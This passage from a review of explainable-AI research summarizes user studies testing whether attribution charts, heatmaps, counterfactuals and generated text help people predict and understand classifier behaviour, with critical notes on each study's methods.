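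The accuracy of simulated and real participants correlated at 0.988 across groups. The researchers had taken the mix of strategies and the parameter values from the same real participants, which makes the high correlation less impressive. A correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference, and on the income data the simulated participants scored 3 to 8 points lower than the real ones in every condition.

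The researchers then used CoAX to simulate experiments that would be expensive to run with people, with 100 virtual participants per condition. More training cases improved predictions up to a point when participants saw no explanations, but made no difference when they saw signed bars. On the wine data, showing more measurements lowered accuracy without explanations but raised it with signed bars. SHAP and LIME gave similar results, while simple gradients did worst. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for studies with people. The result about extra measurements especially needs such a study, because the simulation kept the mix of strategies from the experiment with five measurements, and real people might change strategy when they see nine bars.

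### Seeing, reading and interpreting

CoAX starts from the scores as numbers, so it leaves out the mistakes people make when looking at a chart. For that stage, Bin Rawshan and colleagues point to CUE, a cognitive model that Labarta and colleagues proposed in *See What I Mean?* (2025). CUE distinguishes legibility (whether people can make out the display), readability (whether they know what its parts stand for) and interpretation (what they conclude from it). One user of the mail filter might be unable to tell the chart's two colours apart. Another might see the colours but mistake the length of a bar for a probability. A third might read the chart correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the next message.

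Even specialists have trouble at all three stages. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a generalized additive model, which makes predictions by adding up one curve per feature. The system predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had planted faults in its data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

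One participant found the lengths in a SHAP chart hard to compare and asked whether doing so required "some sort of calipers". Another didn't know what the numbers on the chart stood for. A third saw the jump at age 38 and could not explain it, but concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it. This participant had read the chart correctly but did not treat the strange result as a sign of a fault.

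Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Ten realized that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight realized that 20 misclassified cases were too few to suggest improvements. Both conclusions depend more on general experience than on the charts. The other four problems were faults in the data, and participants caught them in only 11 of 44 chances, even though the researchers gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. Participants' average confidence in their understanding of the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

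Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience with machine learning. Participants had a tutorial and described the axes of each chart in their own words. For charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately, another 16.4% described it partly, and 23.4% just repeated its title. The remaining 54.6% did not understand it, and many of them thought the scores were predictions or correct labels. For charts of the whole system, only 1.9% gave an accurate description. These figures show that people can use a popular tool without knowing what it measures, but they probably understate how many people could get something useful from the charts, because defining a score in writing is harder than comparing two bars.

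Half of the survey's conditions used charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential. People who saw these charts were less confident in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were no less confident in the explanations and about as willing to deploy the model. Across all conditions, two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it. Many relied on intuition or on the mere existence of the charts. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

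### Filling in what is missing

In Xuan and colleagues' experiment with 200 people, "cannot infer from the explanation" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average. They would have chosen it 2.7 times on average if they had guessed at random.

When an explanation contained the answer, 85% of participants got it right with the map of two features, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When the explanation did not contain the answer, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% recognized that they could not tell, where random guessing would give 33%. People who understood more of what the explanations contained were not significantly better at noticing what was missing.

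Participants who drew unfounded conclusions were more confident, but the difference was statistically significant only for the importance chart and the model itself. Xuan and colleagues conclude that more understandable explanations are also more misleading. Their evidence comes mainly from the contrast with counterfactuals, since participants were not significantly worse at recognizing gaps in the importance chart than in the model itself.

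Like the unsigned bars in the *CoAX* study, the importance chart did not show direction, meaning whether a feature raised or lowered the model's output. Participants in *CoAX* had to assume a direction to make a prediction at all. Participants who saw the importance chart could decline to give one, but most still did. An unsigned chart may therefore leave users with a mental model that includes many beliefs about direction that they think came from the chart.

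Users may supply reasons as well as directions that an explanation leaves out. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people fill such gaps with their experience of human behaviour. In their example, a self-driving car reads a 20 km/h sign as 50 because debris covers its camera. It then hits a bump at 50 km/h, leaves the road and crashes into a wall. People who hear this may say the car "believed" the limit was 50 and "wanted" to drive at that speed. They distinguish the debris, which affected what the car "believed", from the bump, which caused the crash without affecting that supposed belief.

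This way of thinking works reasonably well for the car, but it can mislead people who look at attribution scores. Readers highlight text for many reasons, such as marking a definition, a summary or a claim they disagree with. If the mail filter highlights "inning", a user may suppose that it understands baseball and expect it to treat "shortstop" the same way. The filter has only counted how often "inning" occurred in each folder, and if "shortstop" never occurred in the training messages, it has no evidence about that word. One of the office workers who watched the interruptibility display made a more extreme mistake and took the listed features for the manager's own justification.

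Jacovi and colleagues base their argument on research into how people explain behaviour, not on an experiment with attribution scores. They cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which both AI students and other people attributed human-like intentions to a system. But describing a system in human terms need not lead to bad predictions. For example, a user who thinks "it wants to show me popular posts" can still predict how a feed that ranks posts by likes will behave.

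For this reason, they consider an explanation effective if it gives the user a coherent mental model, meaning one that does not conflict with what the system does in other cases. They favour interactive explanations so that users can revise a model that does conflict. Coherence is a practical standard because users can test it, but the result depends on which cases they see. The people who used the age of posts to predict a ranking based on first-person pronouns had a coherent mental model as long as age and pronoun use happened to coincide.

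### When a correct score looks like a mistake

A score may be correct and easy to read but still make no sense to the user. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied this in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, using classifiers trained to separate one-star from five-star Amazon reviews. "Problems" counted as evidence of a positive review because customers often write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" counted as negative, since people mention it mostly when a product doesn't fit. "Minutes" was positive for car products, which people install "in minutes", and negative for pet products, which often don't last that long.

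The study had 300 participants, 50 in each of six groups. Each person saw four puzzling words and decided whether each word was evidence of a positive or negative review and whether an AI system should use it. They also listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way. The right answer to whether the system should use the word was always yes, because the researchers chose only words whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate.

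Without help, participants chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, and just 25% of the time they also said that the system should use the word. Both rates are no better than guessing. This is a problem for explanatory debugging, because a user who sees "problems" listed as a positive word may delete it as an obvious mistake and make the classifier worse.

Some groups saw a pie chart showing the proportions of positive and negative reviews containing the word. Others saw 25 reviews of each kind, or common phrases containing the word, such as "broke within minutes". The last two groups saw the pie chart plus either the reviews or the phrases.

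The pie chart alone made people significantly more accurate, but it practically gave them the answer, so their accuracy shows little more than that they could read the chart. They were no better at describing when a reviewer would use the word, and they didn't find the chart more understandable or helpful than having no tool. Reviews alone helped people describe realistic situations but did not significantly improve their judgements of sentiment. Phrases alone helped with both, but did not significantly help people judge whether the system should use the word. Only the group with phrases and the pie chart did significantly better on all three measures.

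No combination made participants more confident in their answers. Qu and colleagues also warn that the pie chart on its own may persuade people to accept a strange association without understanding it.

### Pairing explanations

If people fill the gaps in one explanation with guesses, a second explanation could supply the missing information. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose a method for choosing pairs of explanations that complement each other in this way. They reject simply listing everything an explanation leaves out, because the list would be too long to be useful.

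In one example, a system predicts a person's risk of a heart attack. An attribution chart shows that cholesterol contributed most, and the person concludes that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that the prediction would change with slightly lower blood pressure and more frequent exercise. But seen alone, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, which the attribution chart corrects.

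A good companion should add new information, may work at a different level of detail, should avoid repetition, and should have enough in common with the original for the user to connect the two. If $H(Y)$ is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount it shares with the first, its contribution is

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

The overlap should be small but not zero. By this standard, a counterfactual and a set of decision rules overlap too much, while a counterfactual and a chart of global importance overlap too little. The formula is less exact than it looks because the framework has no common unit for measuring the information in a bar chart and a sentence. Its proposed indirect measures, such as the number of features or the length of the text, don't show whether two explanations share the same facts. Choosing pairs therefore still depends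 on judgement, which can change. For example, the group had used a global importance chart in their earlier experiment and recommended feature importance as a companion to counterfactuals.

Xuan and colleagues leave tests with users to future work. The closest evidence is the study of puzzling words, where a pie chart and a set of phrases worked better together than either did alone. But both gave information about the training data, and neither was included to prevent a particular misreading of the other. A test of the heart attack example would need to show one group the attribution chart, another the counterfactual and a third both, then ask each group what would happen if only cholesterol fell. It would also need to check whether adding the counterfactual caused new misreadings, because in the experiment with 200 people, barely half judged the counterfactual correctly even when it contained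 the answer.

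## Which explanation formats lead to accurate mental models

Designers who show users an attribution must choose how many features to include, whether to cover one prediction or the whole system, and what else to put on the screen. In the *CoAX* experiment, people predicted the forest classifier's outputs far better with signed bars than with unsigned ones. Most other format choices have had weaker or more mixed effects, and a format that helps on one test of a mental model can fail to help on another.

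### How many features to show, and whether to show the weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied both choices with a linear regression model, which estimated New York apartment prices by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. One version used two features, the floor area and the number of bathrooms. The other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the estimates. Both versions gave the same rounded estimate for every apartment, and everyone saw all eight features of each one, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

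In the first of four experiments, 998 people used one of these four displays and another 252 estimated prices without a program. Those with a program studied 10 apartments, then guessed what the program would predict for 12 new ones. People who could see two weights guessed most accurately.

The amount of arithmetic may explain this. Suppose the program adds $1,000 per square foot and $300,000 per bathroom, then subtracts $200,000. A reader can quickly work out that it will price a 700-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $800,000. With eight weights, the reader has to do eight multiplications and remember a running total. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw all eight weights made larger errors than any other group, including those who saw no weights at all. The weights stayed on the screen during the test, so although the result shows that people can apply two weights, it doesn't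 show whether they would remember them.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the program priced them much too high. People who saw the weights corrected these estimates less than people who did not. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices closer to the American median. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd floor plans, and their last two experiments support this. When participants estimated each price themselves before seeing the program's estimate, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between people who saw the weights and people who did not almost disappeared.

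To catch the program's errors, people needed to know something about apartments and notice when that knowledge applied. Knowing the program's arithmetic was not enough. Seeing its two weights also did not make people follow the program more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them.

### One prediction or the whole system

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared local and global explanations of classifiers that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The classifiers were right almost 90% of the time and people are right only about 60% of the time, so participants could not predict the classifiers well just by judging the reviews themselves.

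The 173 participants, about 25 in each of seven groups, worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the classifier's label and then edited the text to make the classifier less confident in that label, without changing the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. The classifier's output updated as they typed. Explanations appeared only during training, after each guess.

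Five groups worked with BERT, a 2018 neural language model that reads words in context. One group had no explanations, one saw words highlighted by LIME, and one saw words highlighted by Integrated Gradients. For the other two, the researchers trained a linear "student" program to imitate BERT, and it matched BERT on 88% of the reviews they tried. Both of these groups saw words highlighted according to the student's weights, and one also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

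| Explanation of BERT | Labels guessed correctly (%) | Loss of confidence in test (points) | Labels flipped in test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| Student's highlights | 60.5 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| Student's highlights and word list | 55.7 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

Only the group with the word list was clearly better at editing than the group without explanations, by an estimated 14.3 points of confidence (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). With the student's highlights alone, the advantage was 5.0 points and the interval included zero. None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. Participants with the list had apparently learned some words that would push BERT one way or the other, but not how to weigh all the words in a review.

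Highlights can only mark words already in the review, whereas the list also suggested words to add. About 18% of the insertions during the test contained a word from the list, even though the list was no longer on the screen. In the LIME group, 67% of first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with 47% for the student's highlights, so LIME's poor result was not due to people ignoring its highlights. The student gave each word the same weight in every review, so participants could learn a word's weight once and reuse it, while LIME computed new scores for each review. But the student also produced its scores differently from LIME, so the study cannot show that keeping the weights the same across reviews made the difference.

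The remaining two groups worked with a logistic regression, a classifier with one fixed weight per word. In the test, highlights based on the real weights increased the loss of confidence from 5.9 to 8.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this significant, but the interval they report for the difference runs from −0.2 to 6.0. Although the highlights gave exact scores for a simple classifier, they did not help participants predict its labels. Participants guessed 54.5% correctly with the highlights and 53.1% without them.

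Global explanations can also mislead. Software usually ranks features by the average size of their local scores. If one feature scores 0.1 for each of 100 people, and another scores 1 for ten people and 0 for the other 90, both average 0.1. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case from a system that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average score but were among the top three features for only 20% of people, while weekly working hours, which had a lower average score, were in the top three for 34%.

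The researchers showed seven developers the usual feature ranking and then three others, based on the range of each feature's scores, that range without extreme values, and how often the feature was in the top three. The developers became less certain that they understood the system. One said the new rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" on how important each feature was. Another compared the rankings and traced the high average for capital gains to a few unusual people in the data.

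Less certainty may be an improvement, since the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were confident but missed most of the planted faults. But Okeson and colleagues did not test whether the developers' beliefs became more accurate, and they showed everyone the rankings in the same order. Some developers also doubted they would have time to compare four rankings in their own work.

### Attributions, rules, examples and altered cases

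In 2020, Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,100 responses to compare LIME with other kinds of explanation. One of these, Anchors, gives a rule that is enough to produce the prediction. Their prototype method explains a case by comparing it with a similar example, and their decision boundary method shows how the case would have to change to get a different output.

For tabular data, LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation. Prototypes improved counterfactual simulation for both tabular and text data. No method clearly helped people predict a text classifier's output for new inputs. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation.

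*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) lists forward simulation accuracy as 81.9% with LIME, 75.8% with Anchors and 70.7% without explanations. The margins of error are 7 to 9 points, so LIME's lead over Anchors is uncertain. Hase and Bansal measured people's accuracy first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for some of the gain.

In the 2022 paper, learning programs did the same task and scored 94.2%, 89.2% and 82.3% after 16 training examples. The order is the same as for people, but the programs, unlike the people, had the explanation for each test case. With more examples, the programs reached 100% with LIME, possibly because they had learned to read the answer from LIME's scores.

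All these explanations focus on features that affect the system's output, whereas *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) tried showing people the features that don't. An alterfactual changes the irrelevant features as much as possible while leaving the output the same. The researchers invented an AI that judged whether historical documents were forged. It rejected any document of 50 words or fewer, and any of 51 to 150 words on light or medium parchment. The year of creation had no effect.

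The 113 participants saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both or neither. For a 40-word document on dark parchment from 150 BC, which the AI called a forgery, the alterfactual kept the word count but changed the parchment to light and the date to AD 200, and the AI's answer stayed the same. The counterfactual changed only the word count, to 51, and the AI called that version authentic. Participants then predicted the AI's output for eight documents and rated how relevant each feature was.

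People who saw alterfactuals judged the relevance of features better than those who saw counterfactuals (by 0.89 standard deviations) or no explanations (by 0.82). The advantage came mainly from parchment colour, which mattered only for some documents. But the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted the AI. An alterfactual directly shows the answers to the relevance questions, but it does not show the limits of 50 and 150 words, which people needed to know to predict the AI accurately.

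The large effects call for caution because Mertes and colleagues moved participants who had never opened an explanation into the group without explanations. Assignment to groups was therefore no longer random, and people who open explanations may be more careful to begin with. The published statistics imply that only about 45 people remained in the other three groups, roughly 15 with alterfactuals, 19 with counterfactuals and 11 with both. People who saw both kinds judged relevance significantly worse than those who saw only alterfactuals. The researchers suggest that seeing both gave people too much to take in, but 11 people are too few to establish this.

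### Highlighted words and heatmaps

Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, gave people an assistant that predicted whether news stories were true or fake. One group saw only its predictions. Another also saw heatmaps of the words in the headlines and related articles. A third saw scores for the articles and their sources, and a fourth saw all the explanations. Near the end, participants guessed some of the predictions before seeing them.

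The heatmap group guessed 54.65% correctly, significantly less than the 62.20% for the group with all the explanations. The heatmap group also did worse than the group without explanations, but not significantly, so the researchers' conclusion that heatmaps had a negative effect on mental models is too strong. Only the last four stories included these questions, so luck could have greatly affected each person's score.

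Heatmaps changed how people described the assistant. In the heatmap group, 63.5% mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of those without explanations. Heatmap users knew the assistant looked at words, but apparently not which words would make it call a story fake. They also agreed with only 51% of its predictions, while the other groups agreed with about 70%. Mohseni and colleagues consider lower trust appropriate for a system that relies on keywords. But the assistant was right 75% of the time in this study, so rejecting half its predictions was not a good strategy.

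In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested heatmaps on people with machine learning experience. In one task, participants chose which of two classifiers was more likely to be right about each photograph. Both classifiers were supposed to detect trains and buses, but the researchers had trained one on mislabelled photographs, so it responded to cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a classifier's output.

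Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the researchers tested "oracle" heatmaps, which they drew themselves so that simple patterns would reveal the answers. Some participants saw heatmaps only during training, and others also saw them during the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Heatmap | Shown during | Choosing a classifier | Effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 56.9 |
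| SmoothGrad | Training | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad | Training and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Training | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM | Training and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle | Training | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Oracle | Training and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Im and colleagues found no significant difference between showing any of the heatmaps and showing none. Judging from the published confidence intervals, each condition had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Still, it is surprising that people with machine learning experience got a quarter to a third of the answers wrong with the oracle heatmaps, which were designed to reveal those answers. This suggests that making real heatmaps more correct may not help much.

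The heatmaps may also have distracted participants from a simple pattern. When the classifier had found no train or bus in the original photograph, blurring did not change its answer. Of the participants without explanations, 83.3% mentioned this, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. If these percentages stand for 5 of 6 people and 3 of 24, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.2% of the time. This was one of several patterns the researchers could have looked for, but the result resembles the one with the apartments, where people who saw the weights overlooked the extra bathrooms.

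### Two explanations at once

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested two explanations, separately and together, of an agent that had learned to play a simple war game by trial and error. At each turn, the agent chose which object on the map to attack with its tank. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, predicted 14 of its choices and then described how it worked.

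Participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The saliency maps, a form of feature importance, marked the objects that most influenced the agent's estimates. The reward bars split the score the agent expected from each possible attack into parts, such as points for damaging an enemy fort or for harming a friendly city. Participants saw the explanation for each of the agent's choices only after predicting that choice, so it could not reveal the answer.

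The researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, each worth 25%. People with both explanations scored significantly higher than people with neither, by about 23 percentage points judging from the published statistics. But one of the four ideas was that the agent tries to maximize its score, and the tutorial had introduced the reward bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars, so some of them may have been repeating the tutorial.

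Only eight participants noticed a flaw that the tutorial would not have revealed, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent predicted that it would lose points for harming its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy.

Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. At three of the 14 turns, people with both explanations were the least accurate group and people with neither were the most accurate. At one of these turns, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One participant without explanations predicted this simply because that enemy had the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, which objects were enemies, and how healthy they were.

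Anderson and colleagues think the participants with both explanations had too much information. That is plausible, but there would be an 11% chance of at least three such reversals even if the four groups had finished in random order at every turn.

On the three turns with an enemy tank on the map, both groups with reward bars predicted the agent's behavior better than both groups without. The bars covered forts, towns and cities but had no category for tanks, which fits the agent's habit of ignoring tanks when it had another enemy to attack. Many people without the bars expected the agent to defend a friendly city from the tank.

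People who saw the bars also rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only the maps, by 0.54 standard deviations. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand. They cite earlier work by Lim and others, which found that people wanted to know "why" when a system behaved unexpectedly.

Adding explanations also had mixed results in other studies. The group with the fullest explanations did best in the 2013 music study and the fake-news experiment, but not in the study of forged documents. A second explanation probably helps only if it provides something the user needs to answer the question, as the bars did when there was a tank on the map.

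### Familiar features and generated text

Recent studies have changed the content or wording of explanations as well as their format. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, proposed training a system on features that people say they understand. Volunteers rate every feature, and the program keeps the five rated most understandable among those most useful for prediction. The group then tested the idea with users in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026).

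One of the test systems predicted whether people smoked. With the new method, it used age and weight instead of two blood measurements, GTP and creatinine, and was about as accurate as the system with the five most informative features. (Both scored around 75%, averaged over smokers and non-smokers, whereas a system with all 24 features scored 83% in preliminary runs. The limit of five features therefore seems to have cost more accuracy than the preference for familiar ones.)

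Sixty people compared pairs of written explanations based on SHAP scores and chose the one they understood better. The estimated probability of choosing the version with familiar features was about 72% for a system related to smoking and 64.5% for one that predicted whether customers would leave a phone company. Another 59 people rated the explanations individually on a questionnaire, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions.

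Rossberg and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict the systems better. Familiar features could make predictions worse if they encourage people to rely on what they already believe. Someone who has never heard of GTP has no expectation about its effect, but may have firm ideas about how weight relates to smoking. In Chen and colleagues' income experiment, people who saw the real feature names mostly judged the system by whether its prediction matched their expectations.

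A language model can also explain the chart in words. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) sent ChatGPT SHAP charts for a liver disease classifier, along with descriptions of the features and the system's purpose. Five laypeople rated their understanding at an average of 1.55 out of 5 with charts alone, 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with text that used the added descriptions. Two doctors gave average ratings of 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2 for the same three formats.

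Generated text can introduce errors and outside information. In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient, so Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions to its instructions. One published explanation also mentions that a high level of the enzyme GGT may be due to alcohol use. The classifier had no data on alcohol, though this may be good medical information. A patient could easily assume that the classifier's prediction took alcohol use into account, and a rating of perceived understanding would not reveal the mistake.

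*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses attributions to explain language models. It lets users group words into phrases, then deletes different combinations of phrases and estimates SHAP scores from the changes in the model's answers. In one example, a model was asked whether to recommend a steak tartare restaurant to someone who dislikes raw meat. Separating the phrases about tartare and about the restaurant's only dish showed that both contributed to the model's answer.

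Ten people tried the tool and rated how well it helped them understand the language model. The six with machine learning experience gave it an average of 5.8 out of 7, and the four novices gave it 6.3. Four other experts then compared the resulting explanations with those from two automatic methods and preferred the ones with human groupings 64% of the time. Boyle and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict what the model would recommend to a different customer. Arora and colleagues did test prediction, but they used BERT, which is much smaller than current language models and chose between only two labels in their study. It is therefore unclear whether attributions help people predict what current models will output, especially when the output is a long answer instead of a label.

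Sun compares three ways of explaining language models: highlighted words, ordinary prose, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out steps before it answers. Sun treats an explanation's faithfulness to the model, its plausibility to readers and its usefulness as separate qualities. Fluent prose may therefore convince a reader without describing what the model did. Sun's thesis also includes a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdicts on factual claims. People can do this partly from what they already know about the claim, so success would not necessarily mean that they could predict what the model would do.

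### Why tables, text and images give different results

Users have more chances to learn about a feature when it appears often. In a table with ten columns, every row has the same ten features, so 16 training cases show each feature 16 times. A text classifier may use thousands of words, most of which will not appear in 16 short reviews. This may be why LIME helped Hase and Bansal's participants predict the outputs of a classifier for tables but not one for text. The word list in Arora and colleagues' study avoided this problem by showing the most influential words across all reviews.

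Table columns also have names and values, so a user who learns that high alcohol favours one label can apply this to the next wine. A highlighted patch of a photograph has no name, and the user has to decide what it represents. Backgrounds are easy to describe, which may be why heatmaps helped Colin and colleagues' participants with images of huskies and wolves but not with images of foxes.

What people learn from an explanation also depends on how well they can do the task themselves. Most people recognize a bus without help, so they learn little from a heatmap unless the classifier makes mistakes. Few people can recognize a fake hotel review, so they have more to learn from an explanation but less knowledge to help them interpret it.

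Despite these differences, attributions may still not work for tabular data. Eight visible weights were too many for people estimating apartment prices. The studies also used different tests. People predicted the effect of a blur for photographs and edited a review for text, so comparing the two results partly compares the tasks. The table lists the main studies from oldest to newest.

| Study | System and participants | Formats compared | Result |
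|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018 | Apartment prices; 1,250 people in the first of four experiments | Two or eight features, visible or hidden weights | Best predictions with two visible weights; visible weights made errors harder to correct |
| Hase and Bansal, 2020 | Classifiers for tables and text; over 2,100 responses | LIME, rules, prototypes, decision boundaries | LIME 81.9% and rules 75.8% in forward simulation, against 70.7% without explanations |
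| Anderson and colleagues, 2020 | Game-playing agent; 124 people | Saliency maps, reward bars, both, neither | Descriptions about 23 points better with both than with neither; mixed effects on predictions |
| Mohseni and colleagues, 2020 | Fake-news detector; 201 people in all experiments | Word heatmaps, article scores, both, neither | 54.65% of predictions guessed with heatmaps, 62.20% with both |
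| Arora and colleagues, 2021 | Fake-review classifiers; 173 people | Local highlights, linear weights, global word list, none | Word list lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 more points than no explanation; no gain in predictions |
| Okeson and colleagues, 2021 | Income and health models; 7 developers | One global ranking, then four | Less certainty; accuracy not tested |
| Mertes and colleagues, 2022 | Invented forgery detector; 113 people | Alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both, neither | Alterfactuals 0.89 standard deviations better than counterfactuals on relevance; no significant difference in predictions |
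| Im and colleagues, 2023 | Vehicle detectors; about six people per condition | Two real heatmaps, oracle heatmaps, none | No significant differences in accuracy |
| Boyle and colleagues, 2025 | Language models; 10 users and 4 expert judges | Human or automatic grouping of words | Human grouping preferred 64% of the time; accuracy not tested |
| Dwiyanti and colleagues, 2025 | Liver disease classifier; 7 people | SHAP charts alone, with generic text, with contextual text | Laypeople's ratings rose from 1.55 to 3.28 out of 5; accuracy not tested |
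| Rossberg and colleagues, 2026 | Smoking and customer models; 119 people | Familiar or most informative features | Estimated probability of preferring familiar features about 72% (smoking) and 64.5% (customers); accuracy not tested |
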